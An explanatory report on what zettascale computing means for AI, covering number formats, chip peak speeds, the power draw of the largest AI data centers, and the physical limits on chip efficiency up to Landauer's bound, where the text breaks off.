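# Zettascale AI: computing requirements and energy constraints on training and running frontier models

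## What does zettascale mean?

Zettascale computing means performing 10^21 arithmetic operations a second. That is a thousand times exascale, the level that the largest scientific supercomputers reached in the early 2020s. Supercomputer builders made zettascale their next target, and most expected to reach it around 2035. AI companies got there sooner because they fill data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips and count arithmetic done at low precision. By that measure, a few sites have already passed zettascale. The largest of these sites draw about as much electricity as a city, so the growth of AI now depends partly on power plants and transmission lines.

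### Work and speed, energy and power

These operations are mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a unit of speed. Manufacturers write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", which makes the two easy to confuse.

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI trained using about 5×10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations a second, so it would need about 400,000 years to do the same work, and its memory is too small to hold the model anyway. A machine that sustained one zettaFLOP/s would finish in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days.

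Energy and power differ in the same way. Energy is an amount, measured in watt-hours, and power is the rate at which it is used, measured in watts. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 9 terawatt-hours (TWh). Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one gigawatt (GW) of power. A chip's efficiency is measured in FLOP/s per watt. Because a watt is one joule per second, this is also the number of FLOP the chip performs per joule.

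AI developers use their FLOP for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model for users. The same chips can often do either. OpenAI, for example, uses its fleet both for research and training and to serve around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

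A data center's IT power is what its servers, network and storage draw, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility capacity, a PUE of 1.3. At individual sites, facility capacity exceeds IT capacity by 20% to 50%. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because chips sit idle or need maintenance. A company that announces a "one-gigawatt" data center could mean IT capacity, facility capacity or average consumption.

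### Number formats and peak speeds

A figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which sets how many bits each number takes. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of the climate or a nuclear explosion need that precision because small rounding errors build up over billions of steps. A 16-bit number carries at most three or four digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Neural networks work surprisingly well with such coarse numbers because each output is a sum over many terms, and no single term has to be exact. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them per second and per joule.

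Chipmakers also quote two peak speeds for the same format. The higher one assumes "sparsity", meaning that two of every four numbers in a block are zero, so the chip can skip them and nominally run twice as fast. Developers have to prune a model into that pattern first, so the lower, "dense" figure is the safer guide. Nvidia's *H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the product page for the chip that became the standard unit of AI computing, lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity", according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. The dense speed is half that, about 989 teraFLOP/s.

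The next generation, Blackwell, added a 4-bit format. Nvidia's *GB200 NVL72* page gives speeds for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The speeds per chip below are those figures divided by 72, in petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same dense values.

| Number format | One H100 | One Blackwell chip (GB200) | H100s for one zettaFLOP/s | Blackwell chips for one zettaFLOP/s |
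|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.067 | 0.04 | 15 million | 25 million |
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 2.5 | 1.01 million | 400,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 5 | 505,000 | 200,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | none listed | 10 | – | 100,000 |
| 4-bit, sparse | none listed | 20 | – | 50,000 |

A company with 50,000 Blackwell chips can call its machine zettascale if it counts sparse 4-bit arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic the same machine peaks at 2 exaFLOP/s, one five-hundredth of a zettaFLOP/s.

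The gap is widening because Nvidia now gives up 64-bit circuitry to make room for the short formats. On the successor rack, the *GB300 NVL72*, dense 4-bit speed rose by half, while 64-bit speed fell from 2,880 teraFLOP/s to 100 across all 72 chips combined. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood records a similar drop, from 37 teraFLOP/s per chip to 1.2, for the versions of these chips used in ordinary servers.

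These are all peak speeds. Utilization, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. On Linpack, the linear-algebra benchmark behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, machines built on graphics chips commonly reach about 70%, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. Sustaining one exaFLOP/s on Linpack therefore requires a peak of about 1.4 exaFLOP/s. Many real programs have lower utilization than Linpack. At 40% utilization, for example, a zettascale machine would take about two weeks to run the Grok 4 job instead of six days.

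### A million H100s

AI data centers hold several makes and generations of chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. Taking the dense 16-bit speed,

10^21 FLOP/s ÷ (0.989×10^15 FLOP/s per H100) ≈ 1.01 million.

About one million H100-equivalents provide one zettaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for a lab to carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

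Epoch AI, whose counts nearly everyone uses, calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds. This makes no difference for the Nvidia chips in the table, because both generations run 8-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast as 16-bit and the factor cancels. A chip whose speed less than doubles at 8 bits will look weaker in H100-equivalents than it is in 16-bit work. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its list of supercomputers that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and gives more of a rough sense of size.

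Even careful work can omit the number format. Epoch AI put Stargate Abilene, the Texas site built for OpenAI, at 2×10^21 FLOP/s, over 250 times the speed of the cluster that probably trained GPT-4, without naming a format. Its database documentation lists Abilene, the sample entry, at 1,018,696 H100-equivalents. Multiplying that by the H100's dense 8-bit speed gives 2×10^21, so the figure is almost certainly for 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, Abilene's speed is one zettaFLOP/s. Epoch AI used the 16-bit speed for the GPT-4 cluster's older chips, so comparing both sites in 16-bit arithmetic gives a ratio nearer 130.

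### Where the target came from

Supercomputer designers were planning for zettascale before anyone had built an exascale machine. In *Moving from exascale to zettascale computing*, Liao, Lu and colleagues (2018) at China's National University of Defense Technology, home of the Tianhe supercomputers, extended the trend of the Top500 list. They projected 2–3 exaFLOP/s in 2025, 50–80 in 2030 and zettascale in 2035, and specified that they meant 64-bit operations. Their zettascale machine would draw 100 megawatts, occupy 1,000 square meters and deliver 10 teraFLOP/s per watt. The most efficient supercomputer of June 2018 delivered 18.4 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so efficiency would have to improve more than 500 times. They looked to specialized processors, optical links in place of electrical ones, and possibly quantum accelerators, because they did not expect ordinary silicon to provide that improvement.

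Their first milestone held up well. In late 2025, the fastest supercomputers ran at one to three exaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, according to *Zettascale10*, a German news report from heise online.

Intel set a much earlier date. In October 2021 its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told The Next Platform that the company was aiming for "zettascale in 2027", a thousandfold gain in what he counted as five years. The publication took this to mean 64-bit arithmetic and extrapolated from Aurora, the supercomputer for which Intel was then supplying chips to Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It calculated that a zettascale machine built with the parts of the day would need 22.2 million graphics chips drawing 24.7 GW. Even if Intel doubled the computing density of its chips every year and held the power of each server constant, which the publication thought very uncertain, the machine would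 still draw 772 MW.

Intel's zettascale target was a single machine computing in 64-bit precision, as the head of its accelerated computing group confirmed in *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022). Koduri said lower precision would help along the way. Intel's plan multiplied four gains: 16 times from chip architecture, 2 from power and cooling, 3 from moving data more efficiently and 5 from manufacturing. Together they make a 480-fold gain, which would raise Aurora's two exaFLOP/s to 0.96 zettaFLOP/s. Cutress pointed out that the Top500 trend led to only about 10 exaFLOP/s by 2027. Koduri largely agreed for existing designs, which he said might yield 10 times more, or 20 to 30 with every technology combined. The rest, he said, had to come from redesigning the whole system. With a year to go until 2027, 64-bit machines are still hundreds of times short of a zettaFLOP/s.

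In a February 2023 talk reported by The Next Platform, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the speed of supercomputers was doubling every 1.2 years. At that rate, ten doublings from Frontier, the American machine that passed one exaFLOP/s in 2022, would reach one zettaFLOP/s in 2034. But efficiency was doubling only every 2.2 years, and on that trend a zettascale machine would need about half a gigawatt, which Su called impractical.

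AMD showed the same projection again in 2025. Klotz's *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate*, published on the hardware site Tom's Hardware, reported the projection and noted that the cloud company Oracle already offered a zettascale cluster. It did not mention that AMD and Oracle were counting operations in different number formats.

In September 2024, Oracle (2024) announced what it called the first zettascale cloud computing cluster, with up to 131,072 Blackwell chips and a peak of 2.4 zettaFLOP/s. Oracle did not state the number format, but the claim works out to 18.3 petaFLOP/s per chip, which is about the B200's speed in sparse 4-bit arithmetic. Lockwood lists 9 petaFLOP/s for the B200, the Blackwell chip for ordinary servers, in dense 4-bit arithmetic, and sparsity doubles that to 18. The other figures in the announcement follow the same pattern.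 For example, Oracle credited a cluster of 16,384 H100s with 65 exaFLOP/s, or just under 4 petaFLOP/s each, which is the H100's sparse 8-bit speed. Oracle seems to have used the largest number on each chip's specification sheet. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the Blackwell cluster's peak would be about 0.3 zettaFLOP/s, and in 64-bit about 5 exaFLOP/s.

A year later Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a system of up to 800,000 Nvidia chips in data centers within a two-kilometer radius. Oracle gave a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s and a delivery date in the second half of 2026, but again left out the number format. Heise online identified the format as 4-bit and explained that Oracle had simply multiplied 20 petaFLOP/s by the number of chips, without allowing for delays between them. Nvidia's pages list 20 petaFLOP/s only as a sparse figure.

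This machine would also count as zettascale in a stricter format. At 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip, its dense 16-bit peak would be 2 zettaFLOP/s. For 64-bit arithmetic, heise online calculated 32 exaFLOP/s, far ahead of any supercomputer on the Top500 list, assuming the chips are the first version of Blackwell. The later version in the GB300 rack has the same sparse 4-bit speed, so Oracle's headline number would not change, but the 64-bit speed of 800,000 of those chips would be only about 1.1 exaFLOP/s.

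## How much power does a zettascale machine draw?

A zettascale machine built with the chips on sale in late 2026 needs a site with a little over 1 GW of power if operations are counted in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.15 GW if they are counted in 4-bit. Both figures are the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip and by a factor that accounts for the rest of the site's power use.

### From chip to site

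Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, take less than half of a site's power. Epoch AI estimated the rest from three overheads, based mostly on Nvidia's designs for its GB200 rack. Ordinary processors, storage and network links inside the servers add 53% to the power of the GPUs. Switches between servers and management computers add 14% to that total, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the new total. Since 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, a site at peak operation needs 2.44 watts for each watt of GPU power.

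The table applies these overheads to one Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists the chip's power rating as 1,200 watts.

| Part of the site | Power per chip | Share of site power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1.20 kW | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 0.64 kW | 22% |
| Switches and management computers | 0.26 kW | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 0.84 kW | 29% |
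| Whole site | 2.93 kW | 100% |

The servers in a rack of 72 such chips, which is the size of a large refrigerator, draw about 132 kW, as much as 130 American homes. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which the GB200 rack removes with liquid cooling. Many data centers could not handle more than 100 kW per rack when the GB200 came out, so Nvidia also offered a version that spread the chips over two racks (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026).

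Cooling is the least certain of the three overheads. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 is the average of two sources' figures, 1.44 and 1.35, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for Google and Amazon and notes that Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. With a factor of 1.2, a Blackwell chip needs 2.5 kW at the site and the GPU's share rises to 48%. SemiAnalysis's figure is lower still, at 1.87 kW per chip including a share of the cooling, which is barely more than Epoch AI's figure for the server alone. Part of the gap is probably because SemiAnalysis uses its number to work out how much energy running models takes, while Epoch AI estimates how much power a site must have available when every chip is busy.

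### Three calculations

AMD's projection of half a gigawatt for a zettascale supercomputer in about 2035 is the simplest to reproduce. It rests on an efficiency of 2,140 billion FLOP/s per watt:

10^21 FLOP/s ÷ (2.14×10^12 FLOP/s per watt) ≈ 0.47 GW.

The slides in AMD's *Advancing Efficiency* (2023) label this as an extension of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, although Klotz's news report presented it as a forecast for AI processors. The Green500 counts 64-bit operations, as an Nvidia blog post on an earlier winner shows, so AMD's zettaFLOP/s also refers to 64-bit operations.

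AMD started from Frontier, which delivered 52 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2022, and projected that efficiency would keep doubling every 2.2 years, a rise of 37% a year. Reaching 2,140 billion FLOP/s per watt would take 5.4 doublings, or just under 12 years. At Frontier's efficiency, a machine a thousand times as fast would draw 21 GW. AMD's slides also describe how better manufacturing, chip design, memory and AI-driven algorithms could cut the power to 100 MW, but give no date.

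The second calculation uses H100s and 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and the server and network roughly double that. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the first large data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, or 1.39 kW per H100. At that rate, the 1.01 million H100s needed for one zettaFLOP/s would draw 1.4 GW of IT power. The whole site would draw 1.5 GW if its cooling were as efficient as Google's, or 2.0 GW at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4 between site power and IT power.

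A zettascale machine built from GB200 racks and running in 4-bit arithmetic would draw much less power. Nvidia lists each rack at 720 petaFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic, so one zettaFLOP/s takes 1,389 racks. At 132 kW each, the racks draw 0.18 GW. The network between racks, cooling and power losses raise the total to 0.29 GW.

With the same overhead for cooling, the H100 site draws almost seven times as much power as the GB200 site for the same nominal speed. The number format accounts for a factor of four, because a Blackwell chip runs 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit. The remaining factor of 1.7 is the real gain in efficiency from H100 to Blackwell. If both sites' speeds were measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the Blackwell site would need 400,000 chips and 1.2 GW.

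AMD's 0.47 GW falls between the H100 and GB200 figures by coincidence. One zettaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic would take 25 million Blackwell chips and 73 GW. AMD got its lower figure by starting from a supercomputer designed for 64-bit work and assuming 12 years of progress. Its figure is also based on sustained Linpack speed, whereas the H100 and GB200 figures are based on peak speed.

### The newest chips

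Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, again has 72 GPUs in a rack. It went into full production in 2026, and by early December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, as 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

A Rubin chip runs dense 4-bit arithmetic at 35 petaFLOP/s, 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 chip. In 16-bit it reaches only 4 petaFLOP/s, 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the chip's matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats.

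The chip also draws more power. Nvidia offers default power limits of 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and customers can set any limit up to 2,300 watts in software. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting increases the rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less, and several AI labs and cloud companies have run earlier chips below their maximum power to get more work out of each watt. The trade site Hashrate Index puts the rack at about 190 kW on the lower setting and 230 kW on the higher.

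The next table uses these rack figures and the speeds that Nvidia lists, with Epoch AI's overheads for the network and cooling.

| Chip | Chip power | Rack power | Site power for one zettaFLOP/s, dense 16-bit | Site power for one zettaFLOP/s, dense 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | – | 2.0 GW | no 4-bit format |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1.2 kW | 132 kW | 1.2 GW | 0.29 GW |
| Rubin | 1.8–2.3 kW | 190–230 kW | 1.1–1.3 GW | 0.12–0.15 GW |

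Rubin cuts the power needed for a 4-bit zettaFLOP/s by half or more. It brings almost no reduction for a 16-bit zettaFLOP/s and may even need slightly more power, since Nvidia's peak speeds probably apply to the higher power setting. The GB300, which came between the GB200 and Rubin, does about 14% less 16-bit work per watt than the GB200, because its chips have the same 16-bit speed but draw more power (1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*).

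Rubin sites may need less cooling than the table assumes. The racks accept coolant at 45°C, which is warm enough to avoid refrigeration in most climates. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip with everything included. That is slightly less than the racks alone would draw on the lower setting, so Nvidia must expect the chips to run below their limits much of the time.

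Nvidia lists this 100 MW site at 1.4 zettaFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic, or 71 MW per zettaFLOP/s. Liao and colleagues' power target is also 100 MW, but it is for 64-bit arithmetic, in which this site would peak at about 1.3 exaFLOP/s.

Nvidia also lists a higher 4-bit "inference" speed for the site, 2 zettaFLOP/s. This figure depends on circuits that detect and skip zeros in the data. Developers no longer have to prune their models, but a chip gets near the listed speed only when the data contain many zeros. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt zero-skipping will work well, and think the number may turn out to be pure marketing.

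### The largest sites

Companies seldom publish the power or chip count of a data center, so most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI's database. Its researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images, then look for the cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. They count the chillers and the fans on each one, convert these into cooling capacity with a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, and use that capacity to estimate the IT power. To estimate computing speed, they work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, which gives the number of chips. Where a company has disclosed its chips, they calculate the power from the chips instead, which is more reliable.

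Power estimates can be checked against the air-quality permits that backup diesel generators usually require, which list the generators' capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, the cooling formula gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The cooling formula once gave a badly wrong estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The formula does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans on the outside. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

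These are the five largest sites in the version of the database that Epoch AI published around the start of December 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | ZettaFLOP/s in 16-bit | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
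| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.76 | 1.21 |

All five sites have passed one zettaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, but only Colossus 2 and Abilene have done so in 16-bit. Epoch AI expects its computing capacity estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 most of the time, so Colossus 2 would probably still be above the 16-bit threshold if its estimate were too high. Abilene's estimate is only 1% above the threshold, too close to be sure that it has passed.

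Abilene is nonetheless the best real example of a zettascale machine. Its H100-equivalents equal 403,200 Blackwell chips, or 5,600 racks. With a cooling factor of 1.4, the site needs 1.15 GW, close to the 1.2 GW calculated above for Blackwell chips in 16-bit. The two figures agree partly because Epoch AI uses similar overheads throughout, but Epoch AI also had the developer's own figures for power and chips. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, Abilene would draw 0.7–0.9 GW on average. The city of San Diego averages about 0.8 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

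Amazon's New Carlisle site, in Indiana, has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon fills its AI sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. A site's power is therefore only a rough guide to its computing capacity, even among sites built at about the same time.

The ranking changes quickly. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first for power, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Construction schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, all by July. With Epoch AI's usual cooling factors applied, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene have passed 1 GW, but Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta have not. Epoch AI was more accurate about which site would have the most computing power.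 It expected Colossus 2 to lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site has slightly more.

H100-equivalents will become a poorer guide to 16-bit speed as Rubin chips arrive. Epoch AI bases its count on 8-bit speed, so one Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s, although it does the 16-bit work of only four. A future site with one million H100-equivalents could therefore fall well short of a 16-bit zettaFLOP/s.

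### How fast the records grow

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. Over a year, these rates give

computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times
power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times
computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times.

More power has contributed more to the growth in computing capacity than better chips have. Of the 1.7 doublings in capacity each year, 1.2 came from more power and 0.5 from more computing per watt. Half a doubling a year multiplies computing per watt by about 1.4, which is close to the 40% annual improvement in AI hardware that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives and to AMD's 37% for supercomputers.

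The estimate is still rough. The power trend is based on only six records set over two years, and two of those records were New Carlisle exceeding its own previous record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes of the sites within their likely errors, growth in power ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and growth in computing ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

Comparing individual sites also gives a wide range of improvement rates. Colossus 1 had 0.72 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power in September 2024, and Colossus 2 now has 1.18, an improvement of about 25% a year. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which held both records in August 2024, had only 0.34, so the improvement from Papillion to Colossus 2 is about 70% a year. The difference comes almost entirely from the chips each company was using in 2024.

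The two records may not keep growing at these rates. Epoch AI's September 2026 power analysis found that planned expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the trend into early 2027, but the three record-setting sites due in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend implies. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI considers the 2028 shortfall weak evidence of a slowdown, because the sample is small and construction dates could move.

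In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would then catch up with its trend. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, for example, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. With the 1.7 GW of IT power in the September analysis, that is 2.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, nearly twice the ratio at Colossus 2. Rubin racks could reach that ratio in 8-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic they would deliver little more computing per watt than the Blackwell racks already running in Abilene.

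## How much more efficient can computing become?

If the trends of the past decade hold, a zettascale machine using 16-bit arithmetic will need 0.3–0.5 GW by the end of 2030, down from 1.2 GW with Blackwell chips. Ordinary silicon chips can reach at most about 140 times Blackwell's efficiency, according to the best estimate. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of five, and it leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory.

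### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip represents ones and zeros as high and low voltages on wires and transistors. Charging a piece of circuit with capacitance C to a voltage V and discharging it turns about CV² of energy into heat. Longer wires have more capacitance, so moving a number often takes more energy than calculating with it.

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the energy requirements using engineer Mark Horowitz's 2014 figures for an older generation of chips. A picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 joules.

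| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 50 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 pJ |

Newer chips use less energy, but moving data still takes far more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a modern 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 pJ and that reading from a memory chip takes about 5 pJ per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Sending a bit to another chip takes 1–10 pJ.

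AI chips get around this by using each number many times before fetching the next. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.4 trillion bytes from memory, so it must perform about 290 operations per byte to sustain that arithmetic rate. At 5 pJ per bit, reading at the maximum rate uses 136 watts, about a fifth of the chip's 700 watts.

Many jobs reuse data much less. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that data movement dominates the energy use of running models for users, and that peak operations per watt predict this energy use poorly. Lee (2026), who works for the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, warns in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* that the energy used to move data could cause AI's growth to plateau unless chips do more of their computing next to the data.

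### Why smaller transistors stopped being enough

For decades, chipmakers got efficiency almost automatically by shrinking transistors. Under a rule called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, making every dimension 30% smaller also let them lower the voltage by 30%. Capacitance fell by 30% too, so the energy of each switch dropped to

0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of its previous value.

Twice as many transistors fitted in the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as often, using 0.34 times as much energy per switch. The chip's power therefore stayed about the same (2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 1), so it did almost three times the work without getting hotter.

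CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* recounts that Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltage could not go lower without unacceptable leakage, noise and reliability problems. Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor that is supposed to be off. A transistor that runs at a lower supply voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction in that threshold can multiply leakage by up to ten. According to sources that Ho and colleagues cite, leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometer features to about 10% in chips with 0.1-micrometer features.

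If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% cuts the energy per switch by only 30%, and the heat per unit of area doubles if clock speeds keep rising. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and put more processors on each chip instead. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, later reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, but supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. Wires have also become a larger part of the problem because their capacitance per centimeter has hardly changed since at least 2007.

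Koomey's law is the observation that computing efficiency doubles at regular intervals, but those intervals have lengthened. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1950 and 2000 and has doubled about every 2.6 years since, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. Annual growth fell from 55% to 30%.

### What has driven the gains in AI chips

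The estimate of 40% annual improvement for leading AI chips is based on only nine widely used models released since 2019, and the plausible range is 30–60%. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a slower rate of 26% a year, or a doubling every three years, for the efficiency of 32-bit arithmetic across a wider set of 43 chips going back to 2010. The wider set gives a firmer estimate, but the 40% figure may better represent the chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* pairs the 40% with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which must be an error, since efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in about two years.

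Nvidia's own figures are far higher. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, calculated that the efficiency of its chips rose 1,250-fold in 12 years, or 81% a year, and their speed 5,000-fold. These figures credit each chip with the shortest number format it supports and with skipping zeros. Without those two gains, the efficiency improvement is about 20-fold, or 28% a year, close to the rate for the wider set. Dally broke down the gain in speed as follows:

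| Source of the gain, 2012–2024 | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Very little |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | Very little |
| Better manufacturing | 3 | Some, but slow |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | Some, if the data contain enough zeros |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | 2 | Adds speed, not efficiency |

Shorter number formats save so much energy because multiplication involves multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers therefore takes 256 single-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. The saving on a whole chip is smaller, partly because the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length.

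There is little efficiency left to gain from using fewer bits per number. Dally told The Next Platform years ago that accuracy suffers appreciably below four bits, and Epoch AI now sees "little or no room to shrink further". Nvidia has made 4-bit numbers more accurate by giving each small group of them its own scale. In his 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* at the National University of Singapore, Dally said this made them about as accurate as 6-bit formats.

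The gain from doing more arithmetic per instruction can't be repeated either. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data took 30 pJ, while the multiplication and addition took 1.5 pJ. Nvidia's newer chips carry out a block of matrix arithmetic with one instruction, which has cut the overhead from 2,000% of the energy used for arithmetic to about 11%. Removing the remaining overhead would therefore save only about a tenth of the total energy.

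Manufacturing still improves by roughly 10% a year. Dally pointed out that performance per watt rose threefold while the industry's names for its processes went from "28 nanometer" to "4 nanometer", a sevenfold change. Wire spacing, which Dally considers the measure that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

Improvement in energy efficiency since the H100 depends heavily on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin does only 1.2–1.6 times as much work per watt as the H100, depending on its power setting, which is a gain of 5–12% a year over about four years. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain is 28–36% a year, in line with the longer trends. A developer who moved from 8-bit work on H100s to 4-bit work on Rubin would have gained more than 50% a year, but part of that gain came from the change of format, which can't be repeated.

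EPRI allows for one more move to a shorter number format in training, from 16-bit to 8-bit. It projects that efficiency will grow 33% a year from better hardware alone, the average of the 26% and 40% trends, or 52% a year if the shorter format also doubles efficiency over five years.

Dally expects better number formats, sparsity and data movement to improve efficiency another tenfold. An Nvidia test chip shows that the arithmetic itself can improve that much. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, over 11 times Blackwell's 8.3 trillion, but half of its inputs were zeros and it was running at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts. By the CV² rule, an operation at that voltage takes about a fifth of the energy it takes at the maximum of 1.05 volts. But the chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz over its range of voltages, so at 0.46 volts it probably runs at about a twelfth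 of its top speed. A company could save energy today by running chips at low voltage if it were willing to buy many more of them for the same work.

### Landauer's bound

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A stored bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it forces it into one known state, say zero, whatever it was before. The number of possible states falls from two to one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T this means releasing heat of at least

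E = kT ln 2
= 1.38×10^-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693
≈ 2.9×10^-21 J.

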